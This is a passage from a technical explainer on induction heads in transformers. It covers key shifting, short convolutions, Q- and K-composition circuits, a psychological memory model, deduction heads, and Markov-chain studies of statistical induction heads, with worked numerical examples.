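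The gains carried over to larger language models but were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same private data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Training tokens | Average, ordinary | Average, shifted | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion parameters | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 37.26 | 40.88 |
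| 19 billion parameters | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 42.68 | 43.29 |

The smaller shifted model reached an average of 36.46 after 340 billion tokens, about the same as the ordinary model after 500 billion. These are single runs, and the 19-billion-parameter model with shifting did slightly worse on two of the eight benchmarks. In a smaller comparison with 1.5 billion parameters, the shifted model had the lower training loss for all five random seeds.

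It is less clear how much of this comes from induction. At a very high learning rate, training diverged for all five ordinary models and for none of the shifted ones, so some of the benefit may come from smoother optimisation. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of keys and values, some of them shared between heads, and only 17 learned to put more weight on the previous token's key and the current token's value, as an induction head would. Another 50 favour the current token for both and 52 favour the previous token for both, so in these sets the key and value still come mainly from the same token. The last 9 favour the current key and the previous value.

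One of the 17, in layer 17, has $\alpha = (0.08, 0.43)$ and $\beta = (0.34, -0.15)$. It matches mostly on the previous token and copies the current token while subtracting some of the previous one. Smeared keys can't do this because they don't change the values. The model learned no better when Xu and colleagues restricted the coefficients to between 0 and 1, or when they extended the shift to two or three places back.

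### Why the shift belongs on the keys

Shifting the queries instead of the keys does not solve the problem. The current position already has access to its own token, A. Adding the token before A to its query does not change the key at B, which still contains nothing about the first A.

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, compared shifting the keys, the queries and both. Their method adds to each query and key a multiple γ of its change since the previous position, so a key becomes $(1+\gamma)k_j - \gamma k_{j-1}$. The minus sign doesn't matter, since the query and key matrices can learn to reverse it. In controlled one-layer tests, accuracy was 0.949 when only the keys were shifted and 0.811 when both were. Shifting only the queries did worse than chance, and the paper proves that it can't help. They conclude that shifting only the keys is better for induction,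 although the rest of their paper is about shifting both.

They also report that on another induction task for very small models, in which the offset varied at random, the best value of γ was zero at every depth they tried. The unmodified model reached 99% accuracy within 500 training steps. A built-in shift can therefore be useless or harmful when a model already has an easy way to solve the task.

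### Short convolutions as previous-token heads

A short causal convolution generalises these shifts. It replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few vectors before it:

$$x'_j = \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \odot x_{j-s}.$$

Here $w_s$ holds the weights for the vector $s$ places back, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each coordinate has its own weights. Some coordinates can carry the current token while others carry the previous one, much like the token and previous blocks of the hand-built circuit. Smeared keys are the special case with two tokens and one weight per head, shared by all coordinates.

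*On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) tested attention with such a convolution on associative recall, in which the model reads pairs of keys and values and must then give the value for a key. With one layer, the convolution-augmented model kept 100% accuracy in every setting and on sequences longer than the 128 tokens it was trained on. On those longer sequences, the accuracy of two-layer models without the convolution fell sharply. The only other architecture that showed promise with a single layer was Mamba, a state-space model that has a short convolution built in and carries a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier positions.

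The convolution replaces the previous-token head, but the model still needs the induction head to search the whole text for the match. *Zoology* (2023) found that models built from convolutions and gating, without attention, needed a width proportional to sequence length to solve associative recall, while attention solved it at a constant width.

Allen-Zhu's larger models show the same division. They include transformers and three kinds of linear model, which keep a fixed-size summary, as Mamba does. All the linear models already had short convolutions, and some beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. But when Allen-Zhu asked the models for a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of text, every linear model did worse than transformers of the same size.

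Adding convolutions to transformers improved them consistently. Allen-Zhu calls these convolutions Canon layers and places them at four points in each transformer layer: before the attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward block, and inside it. Each adds its result to the original vector instead of replacing it. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, Canon layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4, and the model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach a given score. On BabiLong, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the score rose from 51.3 to 55.3. Canon layers increase the parameter count by at most 0.15%.

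Part 4.1 of the same series reported that even fixed random weights over the past three tokens noticeably improve performance. A model apparently benefits from any reliable mixing of neighbouring tokens and can adapt its other weights to it. According to Allen-Zhu, two much larger open models have since adopted short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin, with 535 billion, applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

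These scores measure the combined effect of several changes, so none of them isolates induction. The Canon layers also act outside the attention, and the improved transformers used rotary position encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions.

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on hybrid models, in which most layers are recurrent or attend only to a few nearby tokens, and occasional layers attend to the whole text. Their prompts had the form A B … C D … A, and they measured how far the logit of B exceeded that of D. Disrupting the information about A that the local layers bring to B's position lowered this margin. They then restored only the original key at B in the next full attention layer.

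In Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly released model, the disruption worsened the result by 1.44, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of that. In a model with 79 million parameters, the figures were 2.71 and 2.68. Restoring the value at B, the query, or a key elsewhere recovered far less. So in these models, local layers perform the previous-token head's function, and the key at B carries their output to the head that searches.

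When Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the short convolutions from trained recurrent hybrids, removing earlier tokens from the query side of the recurrent layer did the most damage. This is consistent with the failure of query shifts in a single attention layer, because the recurrent layer uses its query at B to read the local context, and the result then enters the key of the later attention layer.

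A recurrent layer can also solve the recall task by itself. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the recurrent memory in small controlled models, recall stayed high but the transfer of A to B's position became weak. The model now got the answer from its running summary at the final A, so it no longer depended on an induction circuit to solve the task.

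## Finding the next token by position: Q-composition and other wirings

In the standard circuit, the previous-token head stores A at B's position before the second A arrives. Another circuit waits until the second A, then retrieves the first A's position, adds one, and attends to the resulting position, without storing A at B's position.

A duplicate-token head copies the first A's positional embedding into the residual stream at the second A. Through Q-composition, the induction head then uses that embedding, shifted forward by one position, as its query.

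### Adding one to a position

Moving one position forward rotates a sinusoidal embedding $p_i = (\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ by the fixed angle $\omega$, and a head's weights can include this rotation, $R$. If the duplicate-token head has written $p_j$, the attention score at position $i$ is $(Rp_j)^\top p_i = \cos(\omega(j+1-i))$, which is largest at $i = j+1$.

One frequency separates neighbouring positions poorly. At $\omega = 45°$, the positions on either side of B score 0.71 when B scores 1. Adding a second frequency of 135° fixes this in the six-token text BOS A B C D A. The embeddings now have four coordinates, and the first A, at position 2, has $p_2 = (0, 1, 0, -1)$. Rotating the first pair of coordinates by 45° and the second by 135° gives $(-0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71)$, which is $p_3$. The dot products of $p_3$ with the six position embeddings are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying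 these by 2.5 gives B a score of 5 and every other position 0, so B receives 0.967 of the attention, as in the hand-built K-composition circuit with β = 5. These two frequencies repeat every eight positions, so longer texts need more frequencies.

The duplicate-token head has to avoid attending to the current A, which matches itself perfectly. If it split its attention equally between the two copies, it would write the average of $p_2$ and $p_6$, which is zero here because the two embeddings are exactly opposite. With more frequencies, the embeddings would rarely cancel, but B's score would still drop by about half. The head can prevent this by using position to lower the current token's score.

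Several earlier copies cause a similar problem. In BOS A B A C A, the duplicate-token head writes the average of $p_2$ and $p_4$, so B and C each score 2.5 and get 44% of the attention. In the K-composition circuit, each match has its own key and scores the full 5, so B and C get 49% each. The gap widens with sequence length. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens where all other positions score about 0, B and C would get 1.2% each in the Q-composition circuit and 11% each in the K-composition circuit.

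The duplicate-token head can copy a position only if the residual stream contains one, as it does in GPT-2. Rotary attention doesn't add position to the stream, so the circuit can't work in rotary models, at least in this form. A deeper model could still compute some positional information. For example, a head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives BOS a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. Later layers would have to turn that number into something a head can advance by one.

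GPT-2 also learns its positional embeddings instead of computing them from sines and cosines. A single matrix can map each one to the next only if training has produced a similarly regular structure.

### The evidence from GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues call this circuit a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism and say they have seen evidence of it in GPT-2. They give it one paragraph, without naming any heads, specifying the size of GPT-2, or giving measurements. They knew these circuits well, but readers cannot check their claim.

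A short comment published with the same paper contains much more detailed evidence for K-composition. In it, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes experiments on two-layer attention-only models in which researchers replaced attention scores with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%. Scherlis also found that K-composition dominates the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copies each token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding.

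*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* gives the query, key and value of every head in both circuits, but it doesn't train a two-layer model to see which circuit forms. It says that earlier work found both circuits in two-layer attention-only models. That seems too broad, because Anthropic's models of this kind had no position vectors in the residual stream, and the pointer-arithmetic report concerns GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues mention some Q-composition in their small models, but it brings earlier tokens into the query, which helps to match longer phrases and involves no arithmetic on positions.

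### A model of human memory as a Q-composition head

*Linking In-context Learning* is mainly about a similarity between induction heads and the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a psychological model of episodic memory. CMR describes free recall, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

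CMR explains this with a context vector that changes slowly as words arrive. Let $w_i$ be the one-hot vector of word $i$ and $c_i$ the context after it. In the simplest version, the context during study follows

$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + b\, w_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-b^2},$$

where $b$ sets how quickly the context changes. The model links each word to the context just before it, $c_{i-1}$, and stores the links in two matrices, one for each direction. When a person recalls word $j$, written $w_k$ at that moment, the matrices return

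$$\sum_i c_{i-1}\,(w_i^\top w_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,(c_{i-1}^\top c_k).$$

Both sums are attention without a softmax. The first compares words and returns a context, much as a duplicate-token head compares tokens and returns a position. The second compares contexts and returns a word, as the induction head does in the Q-composition circuit.

CMR does not rotate anything to reach the next word. At recall, the current context takes in a mixture of the recalled word and the context stored with it,

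$$u = (1-\gamma)\, w_j + \gamma\, c_{j-1}.$$

The next word's stored context, $c_j$, is also a mixture of $w_j$ and $c_{j-1}$, so $u$ tends to match it well. The weight $\gamma$ determines how closely this resembles Q-composition. The table gives the dot product of $u$ with each word's stored context for $b = 0.7$, leaving out context left from earlier recalls.

| Studied word | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
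|---|---|---|---|
| The one before | 0 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| The recalled word itself | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The next one | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The one after that | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At γ = 1, only the route that resembles a duplicate-token head remains, and it leads back to the recalled word. At γ = 0, that route is absent, the query is the current word, and each word's key is a fading record of the words before it. This is the K-composition circuit with a blurred previous-token head. The step forward therefore comes from the part of CMR that resembles K-composition, so I think CMR is only partly equivalent to Q-composition.

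The researchers also compared CMR with trained heads. They gave each model 100 common words in random order, twice, and averaged every head's attention scores by distance from the earlier copy of the current word, from five places before it to five after. They fitted CMR's four parameters to these eleven averages. Across the 20 strongest induction heads in 12 models, CMR's mean squared error, scaled by the variance of the scores, was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with four parameters. For the top 50, 100 and 200 heads, CMR's errors were 0.05, 0.12 and 0.12, and the bell curve's were 0.97 or 0.98.

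The bell curve may have been a poor baseline. If the variance was calculated across the eleven distances, a flat line would also have an error of about 1. A narrow bell centred on the next word should fit a typical induction head far better than that, so the fitting procedure may have missed the best curve.

The fits describe where heads attend but cannot identify the circuit behind the attention. CMR also closely fits a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small that attends most to the earlier copy itself. Eleven of the 12 models (the Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) use rotary attention, so they have no positional embeddings to copy.

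The researchers then removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on 2,000 ordinary texts. In most models, this impaired in-context learning more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did. The researchers caution that other heads can compensate for an ablation, and that some other property of the removed heads could explain the effect. Many induction heads fit CMR well, so we would expect this result with either wiring.

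### Interventions that separate the two circuits

The two circuits predict different results when researchers change the signal on one route into the induction head. For the text BOS A B C D A, the predictions are:

| Change | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the previous-token head's output from the keys | B no longer matches | No effect |
| Remove the duplicate-token head's output from the query | No effect | B no longer matches |
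| Replace the record of A at B's position with a record of C | B no longer matches | No effect |
| Replace the copied embedding $p_2$ with $p_4$ | No effect | Attention moves from B to D |

The replacements are more specific tests than the removals. In the model that Redwood Research studied with causal scrubbing, three first-layer heads often attended to every copy of the current token, and the induction heads used their output. Removing that output could therefore weaken induction and look like evidence of Q-composition by pointer arithmetic, even though those heads had no positions to copy. Swapping $p_2$ for $p_4$ avoids this confusion because it tests a prediction about where the attention should go next.

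Changing the positions of the whole input does little to distinguish the two circuits. Scrambling the positions breaks both, because the previous-token head also relies on position. Adding the same number to every position should leave both unchanged, since each uses only relative distance.

The kind of ablation also matters. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, which lets later heads' attention change, from a pattern-preserving one, which holds that attention fixed. Like the earlier ablation of virtual heads, a pattern-preserving ablation hides what a previous-token head or a duplicate-token head contributes to the match. The head ablations in their main results are all pattern-preserving, so they cannot show which circuit a model uses.

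A trained induction head might also use both circuits, because their contributions to the attention score add. Removing either signal would then weaken the match without eliminating it, and researchers would have to remove both at once to see how much they jointly explain.

### V-composition alone

V-composition alone can't predict B by the obvious route, which goes through the first A. The second A can attend to the first A by matching tokens, but the first A comes before B and so can't attend to it.

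Xu and colleagues express this as a property of virtual heads. If the first A is at position $i$ and the current one at $j$, the virtual head's attention to B is

$$(A^{(2)}A^{(1)})_{j,\,i+1} = \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} A^{(2)}_{jk}\,A^{(1)}_{k,\,i+1},$$

where $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ are the attention weights of the first and second head. The sum starts at B's own position, so the route through the first A drops out. Xu and colleagues call it "difficult" for a model to use B in this way, and do not claim that it is impossible.

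V-composition alone cannot produce prefix matching, so it cannot produce a head that meets the behavioural definition of an induction head. Without K-composition or Q-composition, each of the second head's scores depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions. The texts A B C D A and C B A D A both have B at position 2, D at position 4 and A at the end, so from the final A the head gives B the same score in both texts, and likewise D. An induction head would have to score B above D in the first text and D above B in the second, because those are the tokens that follow the earlier A.

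It can still give the right answer when there are very few tokens. Suppose a previous-token head has recorded the preceding token at every position, and the final A always gives 60% of its attention to B and 40% to D. In A B C D A, the final A receives 0.6 of the record of A and 0.4 of the record of C. In C B A D A, these amounts are reversed. An OV circuit that raises the logit of B for a record of A and the logit of D for a record of C correctly predicts B in the first text and D in the second. The same circuit also works for texts that end in C, if C gives 40% of its attention to B and 60% to D. But this scheme depends on fixed preferences for particular tokens and does not copy the token that receives the most attention, so it gives no general rule for repeated text.

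Xu and colleagues conclude that B's position must first receive information about A, even if A is of no use for predicting what follows B. This is true of the K-composition circuit but not of the Q-composition circuit, where B's position contains only its own token and place in the text. The rest of the computation happens at the second A.

### Deduction heads: retrieving the token before

V-composition works well in the opposite direction because B's position can attend to the A before it. After a previous-token head has run, B's position holds both tokens. An induction head matches on the record of A and copies B, but a head can instead match on B and copy the record of A, which completes the pattern A B … B with A.

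Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues found such heads and named them deduction heads in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024). Their model's input lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree as pairs of tokens, each a parent followed by its child, and then gives a goal and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one head each, feed-forward blocks and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

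The first head copies each parent into its child's position. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream, to identify the edge. At the child's position, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because that position can't attend to the child, which comes later. The first head also copies the goal into the final position.

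The second head can now attend from the final position to the place where the goal appears as a child, and copy the goal's parent. The third head looks up that node's parent, and so on. The model climbs one level per layer after the first, up to five levels.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree in which the head should find the same node. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. They measured performance relative to a model that gives every token the same logit, an easier standard than the one Redwood Research used for induction heads.

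On longer paths, the last two heads often did something else. The model also climbed from other nodes in parallel, storing these partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needed. Replacing the contents of those positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths.

In an appendix, Brinkmann and colleagues call the second layer's head a "reverse induction head" that uses K-composition, but their description fits Q-composition and V-composition better. The query is the goal, which the first head copied into the final position. The key is the child's token, and the value is the parent, which the first head stored at the same position as the child. Their formula for the match also puts the first head's output on the query side and the plain token embedding on the key side. The scrubbing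 test does not settle the question, because it checks which node each head writes, not how the first head's output reaches the second head.

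## Matching several preceding tokens: models trained on Markov chains

The standard induction circuit matches only the current token, so it treats every earlier copy of that token alike. Matching several preceding tokens as well can distinguish between the copies, but longer matches are rarer. Nobody knows the best balance between longer matches and more frequent ones in ordinary text, so researchers train small models on Markov chains, where they can calculate it.

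In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. These probabilities form a table with one row for each possible string of $k$ tokens. Researchers usually draw a new random table for every training sequence, so a model can't memorise the rows. It has to find earlier copies of the last $k$ tokens in the sequence and estimate the matching row from the tokens that followed them. This is prefix matching with prefix length $k$.

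Suppose the last $k$ tokens have occurred $n$ times before, and token $m$ came next in $n_m$ of those cases. Simple counting gives $m$ the probability $n_m/n$, which is zero for any token that has not yet come next. If all possible rows are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

$$P(m) = \frac{n_m + 1}{n + V},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The extra 1 for each token is called a pseudo-count. Take a vocabulary of A, B and C and a chain of order 1, and suppose that B has followed A three times and C once. Counting gives B 0.75, C 0.25 and A nothing. The best estimate is 0.57 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.14 for A.

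### One preceding token

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on order-1 Markov chains with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The models came close to the best possible predictions, while one-layer models failed. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Because it attends equally to all of these tokens, its output is their average, here 0.75 of B and 0.25 of C.

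These proportions still have to pass through the final softmax, which takes logits as input. Edelman and colleagues point out that the circuit strictly needs the logarithms of the proportions, but that rescaling the proportions linearly works almost as well. In the example, a gain of 2 gives probabilities of 0.63 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.14 for A, which is fairly close to the best estimate. The softmax gives A some probability, which the counts alone do not. The gain of 10 that suited the hand-built circuit would greatly exaggerate B's lead.

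The models reached this solution in stages. They began by predicting all tokens equally, then used how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to using what had followed the current token. The intermediate solution may delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where overall frequencies were useless, the models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Just before the switch, the first layer also began to favour positions three or five places back, although only the position one place back helps. Calculations for a simplified model show the same odd-numbered pattern, as a side effect of correlations along the chain.

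A transformer can develop a previous-token head without later developing an induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward blocks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten tokens. Because the chains stayed the same throughout training, the models could solve the task either by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence or by recognising which chain had produced it and recalling that chain's memorised probabilities.

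Both solutions start with a first layer that attends to the previous token, so that each position holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. In the solution that estimates the probabilities, the second layer acts as an induction head on these pairs. In the solution that recognises the chain, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and pools the pairs into a summary, which a feed-forward block uses to retrieve the right table.

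Gibson and colleagues traced these circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the induction circuit, the queries, keys and values mostly passed through the first feed-forward block, although the circuit could work without it. Models trained on few chains memorised them, while those trained on many learned induction. Models trained on an intermediate number formed an induction circuit first and later replaced it with the memorising one, so whether such a model contains an induction head can depend on when training stops.

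For chains of order 2, Edelman and colleagues used models with three heads per layer. These models also approached the best possible predictions, after stages of using no preceding token and then one. Models with a single head per layer never did better than matching one token. Edelman and colleagues did not examine the circuit in detail, and their result concerns what models learn in training, while the theorems concern how many heads and layers a longer match needs.

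### Scoring every earlier context

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer circuit for any order $k$. Its theoretical model appends each head's output to the residual stream in new coordinates instead of adding it, which has the same effect as the separate blocks of the hand-built circuit.

The first layer has $k$ heads. The head for lag $r$ attends exactly $r$ places back and copies the token it finds there. Each position $j$ then holds its own token $x_j$ and the $k$ tokens before it. At the last position $T$, a single head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens of the sequence with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position:

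$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, [\,x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}\,].$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 if not. When $k = 1$, this is the hand-built circuit with match score β. When $k = 2$ and the sequence ends in X Y, the score of a token is $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ if it followed X Y, $\beta_1$ if it followed Y but not X Y, and $\beta_2$ if X came two places before it but Y did not come just before it.

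The $\beta_1$ term is ordinary K-composition, since the query is the current token. The $\beta_2$ term uses first-layer heads for both the query and the key, because X has to reach both the final position and the candidate's position. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of their two-layer models used a term of this form.

The score is a sum over lags, with no extra term for a full match. The softmax still favors full matches disproportionately because it exponentiates the score. If every lag has the same weight β, a full match of two tokens receives $e^{\beta}$ times as much attention as a half match, and a half match receives $e^{\beta}$ times as much as a non-match.

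To write down the resulting prediction, let $M$ be a set of lags, $N_M$ the number of earlier contexts that agree with the current one at exactly those lags, and $N_M(m)$ the number of these that token $m$ followed. Let $\beta_M$ be the sum of the weights for the lags in $M$. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the circuit computes

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_M e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_M e^{\beta_M} N_M},$$

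where κ is the score of a BOS token. Without a BOS token, both terms in $e^\kappa$ disappear. The theoretical model outputs these values directly as probabilities, so it has no final softmax to distort them.

Suppose $k = 2$, there is no BOS token, and the sequence contains 14 earlier contexts. One matches fully, and B followed it. Three match at one of the two lags, and C followed each of them. The other ten don't match, and other tokens followed them. With equal weights, B gets $e^{2\beta}/(e^{2\beta} + 3e^{\beta} + 10)$ and C gets $3e^{\beta}$ over the same total.

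| β | B (one full match) | C (three half matches) | Others (ten non-matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |

At β = 0, the head attends to all positions equally, and the prediction is each token's overall frequency. As β grows, the prediction approaches exact counting, which gives B a probability of 1 from a single occurrence. B overtakes C at β ≈ 1.1, where $e^\beta = 3$. Below that, the three partial matches together outweigh the one complete match.

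### How the circuit falls back on shorter matches

Exact counting quickly becomes unreliable as $k$ grows. With a vocabulary of five tokens, there are 25 contexts of length 2 but 3,125 of length 5, so a sequence of a few hundred tokens will contain few repeats of any particular length-5 context. Designers of statistical language models faced the same problem decades ago and used smoothing, which gives some weight to shorter contexts or to all tokens equally.

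Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, from 1980, mixes the predictions from contexts of every length up to $k$ in fixed proportions. To see that the circuit does something similar, write $e^\beta = 1 + \gamma$. A full match of two tokens then has the weight

$$e^{2\beta} = (1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2 .$$

A context that matches both tokens counts once as a context of any kind, twice as a match on one token, and once as a match on both. A context that matches only one token has weight $1 + \gamma$, and one that matches neither has weight 1. Grouping terms by their power of $\gamma$ over the whole sequence shows that the prediction is a mixture of three simpler ones: the overall token frequencies, the frequencies after a match on one token, and the frequencies after a match on both.

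In the example, all 14 contexts count towards the overall frequencies. The one-token matches add up to 5, because the single two-token match counts twice. At β = 2, γ is about 6.39, and the mixture's shares are in the ratio $14 : 5\gamma : \gamma^2$, or 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47. At β = 1, they are 0.55, 0.34 and 0.12.

The shares change with the sequence, whereas Jelinek-Mercer smoothing fixes them in advance. Without the full match in the example, and with β still at 2, the two-token share drops to zero, the one-token share rises to 0.60, and C's probability rises to 0.69. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing also shortens a context only by dropping its oldest tokens, so after X Y it would use matches on Y alone but not matches on X alone. The circuit uses both.

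D'Angelo and colleagues also compare the circuit with Katz back-off (1987), which they describe as using the longest context that has occurred before and ignoring shorter ones. The circuit approaches this rule when β is very large, except that it also uses matches with gaps. But Katz's method also moves a little probability from successors it has seen to those it hasn't, while the circuit at very large β gives an unseen successor no probability as long as one full match exists.

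A BOS token can repair this. In the hand-built circuit, BOS had a value vector of zero and merely absorbed attention when nothing matched. Here its value is $1/V$ for every token, so attending to it adds the same amount to each. With $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha V)$, BOS gets as much attention as $\alpha V$ full matches, and for large β the prediction becomes

$$P(m) = \frac{n_m + \alpha}{n + \alpha V}.$$

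At α = 1, this is the best estimate given at the start of the section. If the example's vocabulary has five tokens, BOS receives five sixths of the attention, B has a probability of 0.33, and the other four tokens have 0.17 each. C's three half matches no longer raise its probability.

After one full match, this head would make the best possible use of that single observation by placing 0.83 of its attention on the first token, BOS. Its attention map would therefore look like that of an induction head that had mostly failed to find a match. The share on BOS shrinks as full matches accumulate, reaching 0.33 after ten.

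Without BOS, the circuit can approximate pseudo-counts by keeping β fairly low. D'Angelo and colleagues derive a rough formula for the right value. In a sequence of $T$ tokens, about $E = (T-k-1)/V^k$ earlier contexts should match fully. With $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$ as before, β should then satisfy

$$\left(1 + \frac{V}{\gamma}\right)^k \approx 1 + \frac{\alpha V}{E}.$$

For a vocabulary of five tokens, $k = 2$ and α = 1, this gives a β of about 1.6 for sequences of 32 tokens and 4.4 for sequences of 1,024. The hand-built circuit also needed a larger β for longer texts, but only because its single match had to compete with more mismatches. In a five-token chain, roughly one context in 25 matches fully whatever the length, so the numbers of matches and mismatches grow in proportion. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has about 41 full matches, compared with about one in a sequence of 32. With more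 full matches, the circuit needs less evidence from partial ones, so it can use a larger β to reduce their weight.

### What the trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the account on chains of order 2 with five tokens. They compared three models: the circuit with hand-set weights, the same architecture with trained weights, and a standard two-layer transformer with 64 dimensions, layer normalisation and a feed-forward block. They trained the last two for a million steps to predict only the last token of each sequence, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities.

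One set of experiments used a table whose rows were drawn independently. What follows Z Y then gives no information about what follows X Y, so the best predictor uses only full matches and pseudo-counts. Without BOS, the hand-set circuit at β = 100 reproduced exact counting and did badly on short sequences. With β set by the formula for each length, it came close to the best predictor. The trained models also came close, and they attended to partial matches as well as full ones. Partial matches give no evidence about the row here, but the tokens that follow them are a mixed sample of the vocabulary, so together they can replace the missing pseudo-counts. With BOS, the trained models attended to full matches and BOS rather than partial matches, as the account predicts.

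In the other set of experiments, partial matches did carry information. D'Angelo and colleagues drew the row for X Y around a row shared by everything ending in Y, which they drew around an overall distribution. No fixed pseudo-count is ideal for such data. The hand-set circuit had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but did about as well as the fully trained models, and both clearly beat every fixed pseudo-count tested. The trained models kept attending to partial matches even when they had a BOS token.

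The models also learned a larger weight for the most recent token than for the one before it. This fits the data, because contexts that share their last token also share a parent row, while contexts that share only their older token generally do not. D'Angelo and colleagues offer this explanation as an interpretation and leave open which weights would be optimal. In the earlier example, suppose $\beta_1 = 2.5$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5$, so that a full match still scores 4. C then gets a probability of 0.36 if the three half matches agree on the most recent token, and 0.17 if they agree only on the older one.

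The evidence for the circuit consists of attention patterns, the trained weights and the quality of the predictions. In the trained models of the special architecture, the second layer's weight matrix had the predicted form, with two blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. The paper reports no experiment that removes a head or alters its output. In the version without BOS, the first-layer heads were already set to copy from one and two places back when training began, so the fact that they still did so afterward is weak evidence for the circuit. The second layer was not set to its predicted form in advance.

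D'Angelo and colleagues also give a reason why the second layer should compare tokens by identity. All tokens in these chains are interchangeable, meaning that renaming them leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged. If the initial weights also treat all tokens alike, training in infinitely small steps preserves this symmetry. A table of token pairs with this symmetry can have only two different values, one for equal pairs and one for unequal pairs, so it can test only whether two tokens are the same. Words in real text are not interchangeable, so the argument doesn't rule out a language model matching "cat" with "cats".

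### Choosing which earlier token matters

In all these chains, how far back the model must look is fixed, and the model has to estimate the probabilities. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reverses the problem. Its sequences all share one table of probabilities, which a model can memorise, but they differ in their lag, the distance between a token and the single earlier token it depends on. Each sequence uses one lag from a short list, such as 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to infer which.

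Their circuit for this task has three layers.

1. The first layer measures, at each position, how well each lag explains the token there. If the token had a probability of 0.6 given the one before it and 0.2 given the one two places back, and these are the only candidates, the lags get 0.75 and 0.25 of the attention. The head copies the position vectors of the tokens it attends to in the same proportions, which stores the two numbers in the residual stream.
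2. The second layer averages this evidence over the sequence. The records of neighbouring positions overlap, so with three lags the circuit uses three heads, each of which reads every third position.
3. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the most evidence. The output matrix then looks up that token's row in the memorised table.

The score in the third layer is the average evidence multiplied by a weight β. At β = 100, the value the researchers used, a lag whose average evidence is 0.05 higher than that of its only rival gets 99.3% of the attention.

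With five possible tokens and sequences of length 128, the hand-set circuit predicted about as well as a method that picks the most likely lag exactly, and so did trained three-layer models. Two-layer models failed with every combination of one and three heads per layer that the researchers tried, and using more than three layers did not improve predictions. The first and third layers of the trained models had almost the same attention maps as the hand-set circuit. The second layer's maps looked somewhat different. When that layer had too few heads for the number of lags, trained models did better than the hand-set circuit, and the researchers could not explain how.

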